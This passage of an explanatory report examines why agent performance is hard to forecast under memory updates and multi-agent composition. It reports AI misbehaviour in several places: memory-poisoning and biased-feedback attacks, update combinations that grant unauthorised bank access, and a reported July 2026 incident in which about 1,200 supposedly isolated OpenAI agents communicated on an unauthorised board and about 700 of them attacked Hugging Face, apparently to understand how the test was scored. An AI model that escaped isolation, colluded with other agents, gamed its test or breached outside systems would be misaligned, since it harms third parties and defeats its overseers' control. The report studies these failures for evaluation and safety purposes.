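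Anyone extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have predicted more of the same. The trend contained no warning, because the cause was an event that had not yet happened. Suppose that in any given round there is a 1 in 60 chance of an event that teaches the agent a bad rule. It would get through 50 rounds without one 43% of the time, so a clean record of that length is unremarkable. Over the company's 200 jobs, the chance of at least one such event is about 97%. A forecast would have to estimate how often these events occur and how the agent responds to them, and a graph of past scores supplies neither. It was one simulated run with ten questions per check, so it shows that an abrupt change can happen and leaves open how common such changes are. (How changing state affects statistical guarantees is a matter for the section on rare failures.)

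Biased feedback seems to be a general weakness. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to planted memories, unreliable tool outputs and biased ratings over many rounds, and the agents' safety declined substantially. Fixed warnings in the prompt did not protect them enough.

When an agent in real use starts to misbehave, it is hard to show that its memory caused the change, because the requests it receives change too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers save read-only copies of the agent's memory at several points and ask the agent the same questions with each copy. Since the questions are identical, any difference in the answers comes from the memory.

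### Where memory helps

Notes can still help agents. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini completed an average of 51.6% of ALFWorld tasks with no memory and 91.1% with summarised logs of past runs in its prompt, over four repeats. Condensed lessons helped less, with averages between 57% and 75% for three published methods. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands across simulated phone apps, lessons sometimes worked better than logs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one lesson-writing method and at most 70% with any set of logs.

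*Mem²Evolve* (2026) reports gains on every benchmark tested when an agent started with memories from part of the same benchmark. Most of the improvement came from a small initial store, and enlarging it helped progressively less. This fits the early, rising part of the curves in ARC-AGI Stream. The company can't use these results to predict what will happen after hundreds of updates on mixed work, because the memories came from the same kind of task as the test.

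Some apparent learning may come only from repeated attempts at the same task. *Hippo* (2026), which introduces a memory method of the same name, measures this effect separately to avoid attributing gains from extra attempts to the memory.

### What the remedies have achieved

The simplest remedy is to keep raw records and never rewrite them. This gave the best results in ARC-AGI Stream, where accuracy with raw records did not decline over the 400 steps. But those records were correct solutions to just six families of puzzles, and all of them fitted in the prompt. *Hippo* reports that an agent that accumulated experience without consolidating it improved at first, then declined until it performed worse than the same agent with no memory. Keeping raw records therefore doesn't always prevent decline. The survey of agent memory gives one likely reason, which is that stored records go out of date.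 For example, a correct account of how the agent fixed a bug may no longer apply after the software changes.

*Hippo* keeps notes on individual attempts separate from a lasting store, and when two experiences conflict, it records the conditions under which each applies. This improved results in all three settings tested, with far fewer stored entries than plain accumulation. The build-cache note became a bad rule because it lacked such explicit conditions.

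Less frequent updates help somewhat. When GPT-5.4's memory was updated after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one, its accuracy after 400 steps rose from 43.2% to 59.0%, still well below the 76.6% it reached with raw records. A larger group of puzzles makes it easier to see which ones belong together, but the agent has to wait longer before it learns anything.

Telling the agent to be sceptical of its notes also recovers part of the loss, though the agent then makes little use of them. Shao and colleagues instructed their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself. The rate of successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, but it had been 0.6% before the agent had any notes. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic search for a better prompt, and the one it found told the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint. With one badly degraded memory store,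 that prompt raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%.

Retesting after each update would let the company go back to an earlier memory store when results drop, but running all 500 test bugs after each of 200 jobs would take 100,000 runs. A fixed set of 50 bugs would cut that to 10,000, but at a success rate of 80% the standard error of each check would be 5.7 percentage points, so slow damage could go unnoticed for a long time. The set should include old types of bug and requests the agent ought to refuse, since a rising score on recent work can hide losses in both. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) proposes similar checks: whether lessons help on new tasks, whether later learning erodes earlier skills, and whether the agent gives up a rule when it stops being true. Retesting finds damage only after the update, and in the customer-service simulation, the agent could have handed out refunds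 for several rounds before the next check.

*Gated updates* test a lesson before it enters the store. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) require every proposed lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check it. The agent then tries the lesson temporarily on up to 40 tasks: eight that it ought to improve, 16 similar-looking ones chosen to expose an overgeneral rule, and 16 that the agent can already do. A lesson enters the store only if it helps on the first group and does almost no harm on the other two. If it fails in a recognisable set of cases, the agent may narrow the lesson's conditions once and try again.

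In one run, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed the gate. Another 101 helped enough on their intended cases but failed an average of 23% of the tests for overgeneral rules. An agent that judged lessons only by whether they had worked would have stored all 101. Over the whole study, 3.6% of stored lessons turned out to be harmful. Removing the tests for overgeneral rules raised that share to 10.6% and lowered average completion on AppWorld from 78.8% to 75.8%. Replacing the measured results with a language model's assessment of each lesson lowered completion further, to 74.1%, so the gate's value seems to come largely from running the lessons rather than reading them.

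This is the best evidence so far for any of the remedies, but it has limits. A harmful rate of 3.6% would leave about seven bad lessons among 200 accepted ones. Sixteen clean results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. The agent may propose three lessons per episode, and testing them can take up to 120 trial tasks, each run with and without the lesson. Tang and colleagues also include only tasks whose outcome can be confirmed by software or some other external check. The company's agent meets this condition because it can rerun the tests on bugs it has already fixed. A customer-service agent that has just earned a high rating for a refund has no comparable way to find out that it learned the wrong lesson.

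## Why the scores of components do not give the score of the whole

For its third change, the company wants to add a second agent to review each repair. Later it may divide the work further, with separate components to read the bug report, find the faulty file, write the repair, write a test for it and review the result. The company would like to calculate the score of the whole system from separate tests of each component, which are far cheaper than testing every possible combination.

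### Multiplying accuracies

Suppose each of the five components succeeds on 90% of bugs, and the system succeeds only if all five do. If the components fail independently, the system's success rate is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

This is the same arithmetic as for a chain of steps within one agent's run, with components in place of steps.

Independence is only one possibility. Out of 100 bugs, each component fails on ten. If all five fail on the same ten, the system fixes 90 bugs. If no two components ever fail on the same bug, they spoil 50 between them and the system fixes the other 50. Other patterns give results in between. For n components with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the rate at which they all succeed has to lie between two limits, the *Fréchet bounds*:

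1 − (1 − p₁) − … − (1 − pₙ) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. The bounds hold however the failures are related, but they widen as components are added. If ten components each score 90%, the system's score can be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

Bounds on a system's success rate calculated from separate tests of its components hold only if each component is as accurate inside the system as it was in its own test. Suppose the component that writes repairs scored 90% when engineers had marked the faulty file for it. Inside the system, it works from another model's often vague description of the fault and succeeds on only 40% of bugs. The whole system then can't succeed on more than 40%, although the bounds put the minimum at 50%.

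The system can also do better than its components' scores suggest. If the first component turns rambling bug reports into clear ones, the later components may do better than they did in their tests. The system may also succeed when one component fails, as when the repair-writer finds the right file after the previous component has pointed to the wrong one. So if the company doesn't know how the components' inputs will change, the separate scores put no limit on the score of the whole.

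When every component has to succeed, one formula is always correct:

P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

Here P(2 | 1) is the chance that the second component succeeds on bugs where the first has succeeded, using what the first passes to it. Nobody can measure these conditional probabilities by testing each component separately. The company would have to test at least some components joined together, and it would help to know how many it must join at a time.

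### A test of the product rule

*Atlas* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) tested the product rule on systems that answer questions from documents. In the simplest system, a *retrieval pipeline*, one component finds passages, a second (the reranker) puts the most relevant ones first, and a language model writes an answer from them. Combining two rerankers, eight language models and several settings for how many passages to pass on gave 96 versions. The researchers predicted each version's accuracy by multiplying its components' benchmark scores, then measured it by running the version on 100 questions.

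Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.295 for the retrieval pipeline. This measure is 1 if two rankings agree completely, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. An extended version of the pipeline added a router, which sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, and a revision loop, in which one model criticises an answer and another improves it. The table gives the rank correlation for three ways of predicting accuracy.

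| Workflow | Versions | Product of benchmark scores | Product of scores measured in the workflow | Chained measurements of adjacent components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval pipeline | 96 | 0.295 | 0.555 | 0.947 |
| With router | 128 | 0.186 | 0.425 | 0.921 |
| With revision loop | 60 | −0.372 | 0.619 | 0.783 |
| With router and loop | 216 | 0.068 | 0.294 | 0.882 |

The product of benchmark scores was almost useless for ranking versions of the full workflow. The version with the highest product was 0.657 less accurate than the best version, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the retrieval pipeline, the gap was 0.322. For the revision loop alone, the predicted order was partly reversed, although the version with the highest product happened to be the best.

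Measuring components on the workflow's own data instead of on outside benchmarks (middle column) raised the correlation for the retrieval pipeline from 0.295 to 0.555, so the original correlation was low partly because the benchmarks tested something different. Most of the remaining improvement came from dropping the assumption that each component's accuracy is a fixed number.

The method in the last column sorts each component's output into four levels of quality. For every pair of adjacent components, it measures how often each level of output from the first leads to each level from the second, and then chains these measurements. Suppose a reranker puts a good passage first 80% of the time, and a language model answers 90% of questions correctly when the reranker does so and 20% when it does not. The chained prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. With only one level of quality, the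 method reduces to a product. Going from one level to two gave the largest improvement, so the most useful thing to know seems to be whether the previous component did well or badly on the same question.

One of the two rerankers had the higher benchmark score but worked worse with the components that came after it. A program that used the product rule to assemble the full workflow within a cost limit chose this reranker, and the resulting system was 0.22 to 0.35 less accurate than the best one available.

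For a simple pipeline, joining components two at a time may be enough. Gravara and colleagues put the saving at up to 2.6 times compared with testing every complete version, and their simulations suggest that it grows with the number of alternatives for each component. Loops are harder because the method assumes that the quality of the next output depends only on the quality of the current one, so after several rounds its predictions no longer account for how good the retrieved passages were. With three or more rounds of revision, it predicted that versions differing only in their retrieval pipeline would differ in accuracy by at most 0.03, but they differed by up to 0.36.

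All these results come from one set of questions and fairly small language models. The method also needs a way to grade the output of every component. The company could check automatically whether a component has found the right file, but grading a summary of a bug report would be harder.

### The harness as a component

Even a system with a single model has a second component, its harness. A harness has no accuracy of its own, because it solves nothing without a model. The product rule therefore cannot include the harness, although changing the harness can affect the score as much as changing the model.

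The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The company can't measure a harness's effect once and apply it to every model, because the effect differs between models, as it did in the comparison by Dan and colleagues.

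Even the model, one component of a system, can perform differently depending on which company runs it. Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on a set of difficult science questions through 15 companies that run it for customers. It scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others. According to The Decoder, the causes of such differences include truncated answers, token limits lower than advertised, and settings that did not reach the model correctly.

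The largest recent difference between one model's scores in two harnesses is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers. The Provider Adapter harness includes features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

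The two figures are useful for different purposes, though people have argued about which is the real one. The first is better for comparing Astra with another developer's model under equal conditions, and the second for judging what Astra can do with software built for it. A customer who puts Astra into a third harness can't rely on either figure. Someone who saw only the 62.7% might also have concluded that the model lacked the ability to solve the remaining environments, when a different way of managing its context was enough.

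### Teams of agents

Adding agents to a system raises the same problem on a larger scale. The most systematic attempt to find a rule is by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- a *single agent*, which does all the work;
- *independent* agents, which attempt the task separately, after which a final step joins their outputs without comparing them;
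- a *centralised* team, in which an orchestrator gives out subtasks and reviews the results;
- a *decentralised* team, in which the agents debate as equals;
- a *hybrid* team, which has an orchestrator but also lets the agents talk to each other.

Extra tokens can raise success by themselves, so to compare teams fairly with a single agent, the study gave all five arrangements the same tools, prompts and total budget, on average 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The current version of the study covers 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows success rates on the four benchmarks with the most tasks.

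| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Averaged over these benchmarks, the single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and the centralised team on 46.3%. The choice between them still matters, because the team scored 28 points higher than the single agent in finance and 29 points lower in planning.

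The records of individual runs suggest why. Financial analysis involves searching news, company filings and other sources, which several agents can do at the same time. To craft an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, then moves the materials, then crafts the object. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting, though only the third had anything useful to do, and the team used much of its small budget on messages.

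That budget limits what the company can learn from the study. The company's agent had 1 million tokens per bug in the test, about 200 times the study's budget, so messages between agents would take up a much smaller share. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to the company's work, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 2 to 15% of the single agent's score. But each configuration attempted only 20 bugs, so each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

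Nobody could have predicted the teams' results from the models' separate scores either. On web research, Anthropic's models did better in a centralised team when a weak model directed strong ones (42%) than when all of them were strong (32%). With 50 to 100 tasks per configuration, a difference of this size could be chance. Weakening part of the team made OpenAI's and Google's centralised teams worse.

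### What the fitted model predicts

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict a configuration's success rate. Its 20 coefficients cover the model's general capability, the number of agents and tools, a single agent's success rate, and measures of how the agents worked together, such as how many messages they exchanged and how much work they duplicated. They tested the formula by *cross-validation*, fitting it to part of the data and predicting the rest.

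The full formula had an R² of 0.373. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 0 means no better than always guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. A simpler formula that used only capability, tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Measuring how the agents coordinate, which requires running the team first, improved R² by only 0.013.

People often quote higher figures from the first version of the study, which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and reported an R² of 0.513. Adding two benchmarks made the R² much lower, as one would expect if the original formula had partly fit peculiarities of the first four. The first version also reported an R² of 0.89 for benchmarks left out of the fit. The current version instead calls predicting success rates on a new kind of task a challenge. It still claims that the formula picks the best arrangement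 for 87% of held-out configurations, but those configurations come from benchmarks used to fit the formula.

The first version claimed that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, and centralised teams 4.4-fold. The independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, which is 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4%, so the 17.2-fold figure cannot be a ratio of failure rates, although many readers would take it as one.

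In the current version, teams fail tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The figures from 4.4 to 17.2 now describe *trace-level* amplification, which is the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in each run's record. In the new fit, neither this quantity nor its interaction with the number of tools has a statistically significant effect on success. Errors may still multiply as they pass between agents, but this study no longer offers much evidence that they do.

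The study also proposes a practical rule that a team stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers added later. But the debating team on office tasks is an exception. The rule's term in the formula is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark. With six benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether teams fail because single agents already do well or because the tasks can't be divided.

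### Sound components that conflict

Joining components can also create kinds of failure that none of them has alone. In the teams that Kim and colleagues studied, some errors came from misunderstood messages or conflicting assignments, which a single agent can't have. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated communication rules.

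Software engineers call one version of this problem *feature interaction*: two features work correctly alone but conflict when combined. The standard examples come from telephone networks, where call waiting and call forwarding each handle a second call to a busy line. If a customer has both, the network requires another rule to determine which one acts.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the affected colleagues, telling them the reason. Each tool works correctly. Testing the email tool would show whether messages arrive, and testing the calendar tools would show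 whether they return the right events, but neither test would detect that the agent had passed private information from the calendar into an email.

Doshi and colleagues propose to block such paths with rules enforced by software outside the model. One example is a rule that private event details may never enter an email to someone who isn't attending. They described the tools and rules in a formal language and had a program search all sequences of actions up to a certain length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. Here a property of the whole follows from properties of the parts, because the rules restrict which data can reach which tool, regardless of how often the model makes a good decision. This still depends on someone labelling the private data correctly.

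Many agents now also change their own components as they work, including their notes and, for some agents, their instructions, stored procedures and tools. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changes that are safe separately are also safe together. It illustrates the danger with two updates to an agent. One, to its instructions, adds Bob to a group of authorised people. The other, to its memory, adds a bank account to the list that this group may use. Bob can use the account only after both updates, because he must be in the group and the account must be on its list.

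For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither, with each alone and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe with neither update, and both safe and able to do its work with each one alone. They also inspected the agent's actions for evidence that the combination caused the violation. They used the same method to test sets of three updates in which every smaller combination was safe.

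| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In total, 43 pairs of updates and 18 sets of three were unsafe. None of the updates came from an attacker. The rates vary too much between benchmarks to serve as an estimate for other agents, and they all come from one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B. Still, a developer who had checked every update and every pair would have approved all 18 unsafe sets of three.

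Checking larger combinations soon becomes impractical. An agent with 200 notes, ten instructions and ten tools has 4,100 pairs of items from different components and 20,000 sets of three with one item from each. Each new note adds 120 combinations. Retesting the whole system after every update can miss unsafe combinations, because a test run uses only some of the notes and tools. On the banking tasks, a method of this kind let 6 of the 22 unsafe pairs through.

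Zhang and colleagues instead record which items are likely to interact and check a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. Their monitor checked about a third of the agent's actions and let 2 of the 22 through. Checking every action let one through but took three times as long. The company could use such a monitor to stop unsafe actions, but it would still have no forecast of how often they will arise.

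### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The combinations discussed so far were deliberate. In July 2026, many agents formed a combination that their developer, OpenAI, had tried to prevent. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

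An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, they seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

A test of one agent could not have produced this exchange, because no other agent would have been there to answer its messages. Even a test of many agents, run one at a time, could easily have missed the first step. The real rate is unknown, but if one agent in 1,000 would find a way to reach the others, a test of 100 separate agents would include such an agent about 10% of the time, while a group of 1,200 would include at least one about 70% of the time.

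The number of agents that took part is even harder to predict from individual behaviour. At a rate of one in 1,000, we would expect one or two agents out of 1,200 to misbehave. But once the agents can communicate, one agent's discovery is available to all the others, so their actions are no longer independent. Multiplying an individual rate by the number of agents then gives no useful estimate of how many will join.

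In the notation of the first section, OpenAI had the wrong value of c. It intended to run 1,200 separate systems but was running one system of 1,200 agents with a shared board. The prediction that a fault in one agent would stay with that agent depended on the agents being isolated, and a single agent's score does not show whether that isolation will hold.

The incident shows that a developer needs evidence about how its components are actually combined, which may differ from what it planned. It doesn't show how much of the attack was due to communication between the agents. Some agents might have attacked Hugging Face on their own, and finding out would require rerunning the same agents with working isolation.

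### When a second component helps

Combining components can also make a system more reliable than any of its parts. The centralised team in finance succeeded nearly twice as often as a single agent on the same budget. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a preprint by Banu, describes a case in which developers trained five coding skills together, including finding faults, editing code and reviewing it. The skills did not interfere with each other, and performance was 18.7% better on average than with separate training. Joint training may have helped by letting each skill adapt to the output of the others, whereas components bought separately have not been adapted to each other.

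The most dependable benefit should come from independent checking. Suppose the company uses two reviewers, each of which misses 10% of faulty repairs, and accepts a repair only if both approve it. If they miss faults independently, only 1% of faulty repairs get through. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% get through. In general, when each reviewer misses a share m, the share that both miss is

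m² + r m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 0.1 and r at 0.5, it is 5.5%. This is still an improvement on one reviewer, but a forecast based on independence would be too optimistic by a factor of more than five.

The study of agent teams provides some evidence that checking reduces factual errors. Teams in which the agents checked each other's results, or an orchestrator checked them, had a factual error rate 22.7% lower on average than a single agent's, and 31.4% lower in finance, where results are mostly numbers and easy to verify. Independent agents, whose outputs nobody compared, made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent. But the teams that checked results did much worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft, so fewer factual errors did not always lead to more completed tasks.

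Using a different model as the reviewer may reduce the correlation between errors, but it doesn't guarantee that they are independent. In a small trial on web research, debating teams that mixed models gained only about 2 percentage points, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger model in the mixture.

Adding a second reviewer also means that more sound repairs are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound repairs, two independent reviewers will together reject nearly 10%. To find out whether the second reviewer is worth adding, the company can give both reviewers the same set of sound and faulty repairs and count how often they make the same mistake. The repairs should come from the company's own agent, since a reviewer that catches faults in code written by people may overlook faults in code written by another model.

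## What theory can predict today

More tokens, more notes and more agents all changed results in ways that no one could have predicted from the original test scores. The company can test each new arrangement, but a theory that predicted some of the results would let it pay for fewer tests.

### Whether prediction beyond the test needs a theory

The argument that it does has four steps:

1. A pattern fitted to measurements contains no information about where it stops holding.
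2. People use AI systems under conditions outside the range of those measurements.
3. So something other than the pattern has to settle whether it still holds there.
4. Only a theory can settle it.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. For example, GPT-5.4's accuracy on grid puzzles rose over its first 100 memory updates and then fell. Step 2 is a fact about how companies use these systems. Companies sometimes don't know they have left the range, as when OpenAI wrongly believed its agents were isolated from each other. Step 3 follows from the first two.

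Step 4 does not follow, because the company can also settle the question with a new measurement instead of a prediction. Each of AISI's longest runs cost about $10. At that price, the company could try all 500 test bugs at the higher limit for about $5,000.

People who think measured regularities are enough can also point to the history of engineering. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that aeroplanes were developed largely by trial and error before there was a theory of aerodynamics. Many physical laws also began as regularities that nobody could explain. One is Hooke's law, which states that a spring stretches in proportion to its load. The law fails when the load is heavy enough to deform the spring permanently, and it doesn't include that limit. Engineers find the limit by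 loading samples until they give way, and then stay well below it. If sample cables hold up to 10 tonnes, an engineer might allow 2 tonnes, a safety factor of five.

An engineer can set a safety margin for a steel cable without knowing why steel gives way, but does need to know that load is what breaks the cable and that a cable that holds 10 tonnes will also hold 2. The tests also go beyond the load the cable will carry in use, so the margin avoids extrapolation by keeping use inside the tested range.

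The company can do much the same for the reasoning budget. Tokens are easy to count, so it can test its agent at 100 million tokens and then allow only 50 million. It should also test several budgets in between, because a smaller budget isn't always safer. Memory is harder, because the damage depends on what the agent learns rather than on the number of updates. An agent that has handled 400 updates safely on one kind of work may learn a disastrous rule from its next customer. Composition has no scale on which to keep a margin, since there is no halfway point between 1,200 isolated agents and 1,200 agents with a shared message board.

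A fairly modest theory can help here by identifying the right quantity to keep within limits. Simon and colleagues give the example of fluid in a pipe, which flows smoothly or breaks into turbulence depending on its *Reynolds number*:

Re = ρvd / μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, v its speed, d the width of the pipe and μ the fluid's viscosity. Calculating the motion of a turbulent fluid is extremely difficult, but calculating the Reynolds number takes a minute. An engineer can test water in a narrow pipe and apply the result to oil in a wide pipe of the same shape if the Reynolds number is the same in both. Nobody has found a comparable number for an agent with 200 notes. The engineering reply therefore works where people know which quantities define a safe operating range and can test beyond that range. Those conditions are closer to being met for tokens than for memory or composition.

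### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers, argue that a theory of neural networks is already emerging. They call it *learning mechanics*, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion, and they point to five lines of work:

- *solvable settings*, which are simplified networks whose training researchers can calculate exactly, such as networks without nonlinear steps, which learn the strongest patterns in their data first;
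- *limits*, in which the width or depth of a network goes to infinity and the mathematics becomes simpler, much as the ideal gas law assumes infinitely many particles;
- *empirical laws* that relate a few large-scale quantities, including scaling laws;
- *theories of hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose before training;
- *universal behaviour*, as when image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

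One of their best examples concerns the size of the steps in training. *Gradient descent*, the basic training method, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount equal to the slope times a constant η, the *learning rate*. Take a network with a single weight x and a loss of (s/2)x², which is a valley with its lowest point at zero. The *sharpness* s measures how tightly the valley curves. The slope at x is sx, so one step changes the weight to

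x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

The weight approaches zero only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, so the sharpness s must be below 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 15, each step takes the weight across the valley to half its previous distance from the bottom, while at 25, each step takes it to one and a half times its previous distance.

In a real network, which has many weights, sharpness is the curvature in the most tightly curved direction. The simple calculation suggests that training should break down once sharpness passes 2/η. Cohen and colleagues checked this in 2021 by training three kinds of network on small photographs at several learning rates. At each learning rate, sharpness rose at first and then stayed at or just above 2/η. Later work explained that training survives because, when the weights start to swing across the valley, the swings push the network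 towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Simon and colleagues report that equations based on this account closely match the weights' path in experiments.

This is a real prediction, since a developer can calculate before training begins where sharpness will level off. It applies to gradient descent that uses all the training data at every step. Developers train language models on small batches of data with more complex methods, and researchers have only partly extended the account to those methods. Researchers also lack a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

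Another result is closer to what the company wants because it concerns extrapolation. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small network is usually too high for a large one. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and derived a different way to scale the initial weights and learning rates with width. In tests of this method on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, the best rate stayed almost the same at every width. A developer can therefore find the best rate on a small model, which takes less compute, and use it on a large one. The theory gives conditions under which a small-scale measurement carries over, but it assumes infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

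Learning mechanics is mostly about training, and its goal is to predict averages accurately rather than to guarantee worst-case behavior. Its equations have no term for a reasoning budget, a store of notes or a team of agents. The theory has large gaps even on training. For example, nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent of a scaling law from the data and the architecture, so developers still have to fit it.

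Critics object that such theory has had little contact with frontier language models, and that engineers who train language models rarely use it. They add that most of the work derives effects that experimenters had already found. They accept the transfer of learning rates as an exception, but point out that people can also find such rules by experiment or from very simple models. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice and that the objects it explains are primitive compared with large language models. They answer that partial theories are useful long before anyone can explain a whole model, and that most sciences took decades to develop.

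For the company's purposes, the critics are right at present. Simon and colleagues themselves compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities to psychology, and they place learning mechanics furthest from the study of capabilities. Even with a complete theory of training loss, the company would still struggle to predict success on a particular task, because loss is a poor guide to it.

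### One formalism for work, memory and organisation

A second theoretical project starts from systems in use. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) describes work budgets, retained information and collective organisation in one formalism, so the formalism covers all three quantities in S(t, k, c).

A system starts in some state r, which includes its weights and anything else it has stored. It receives a task, and possibly extra input such as a hint, up to a length λ. *Work* is the number of operations it performs, counted by a fixed rule. The basic quantity is the least work with which the system can reach a performance level q:

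w(r, λ, q)

The main definitions build on it:

- *Depth* is the least work needed when the extra input can be only slightly longer than the shortest program that produces an acceptable answer on a fixed reference computer.
- *Grasp* is the set of performance levels that the system can reach at each work budget, with λ fixed.
- *Grasp dominance* holds between two systems when one can match every level that the other reaches, with no more work.
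- *Work-reducing information* is stored information that lowers the least work for a task when everything else stays the same.

Sunehag's main example is a chess engine. In an endgame with only a few pieces left, the rules of chess already determine which moves win. The answer is simple to describe but deep, because a short program can find a winning move, but only after a long search. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the search takes 10 million operations and that an endgame table, which stores results computed in advance, reduces this to 100. The table is then work-reducing information that saves 9,999,900 operations on this position, not counting the work of building it.

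A hint about the position could also shorten the search, but it is part of the input, and the engine won't have it in the next game. If λ is large enough for the hint to contain the winning move, the engine needs very little work even without the table, so the table may save nothing. The knowledge an engine appears to have therefore depends on how much help the test allows.

The ranking of two engines may also depend on how many operations they are allowed. Suppose engine A reaches master level with 1 million operations and grandmaster level with 100 million, while engine B needs 2 million and 50 million. A would rank first in a test limited to 1.5 million operations, but B would rank first in a test limited to 60 million.

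Some of Sunehag's results are theorems about fully specified cases. In one, a procedure looks for a secret string of binary digits by trying the possibilities in order, and the correct string comes last. Each digit that a hint reveals halves the number of trials, so finding a 20-digit string takes 1,048,576 trials without a hint and 1,024 with ten digits revealed. In another case, two components receive one binary digit each and have to report whether the digits differ. A single process that sees both digits needs 5 operations, two components with assigned roles need 13, and two without roles need 18. If ten workers each suit exactly one of ten roles, finding out who suits which can take 45 trials.

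These numbers are exact because Sunehag specifies the procedure and the resources each operation uses. Other theorems nearly restate the definitions, such as the proof that dominance at every budget is equivalent to needing no more work at any level. The account of recursive self-improvement is mainly a definition. It requires each new system to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor, or a larger one with the same resources. Researchers can test systems against this definition, but they can't use it to predict that any real system will meet it.

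The formalism does not yield a numerical forecast for a real system. In the main text's example, two hypothetical models that succeed on 10% and 40% of independent attempts need 22 and 5 attempts to have at least a 90% chance of succeeding once or more. The calculation takes the success rates as given, so to apply it to the bug-fixing agent, the company would have to measure how often the agent succeeds at each budget, which is the curve it hoped to predict. Least work is also hard to measure, because a successful run gives only an upper limit on it. Depth is harder still, because no program can find the shortest description of every object.

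Sunehag also cites an estimate by Ord, based on curves that OpenAI published, of how token use grows when agents work as a team on a security benchmark. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total, and sixteen needed about twice as many as four. This result fits the formalism, which counts coordination as work, but a tenfold increase would have fit equally well.

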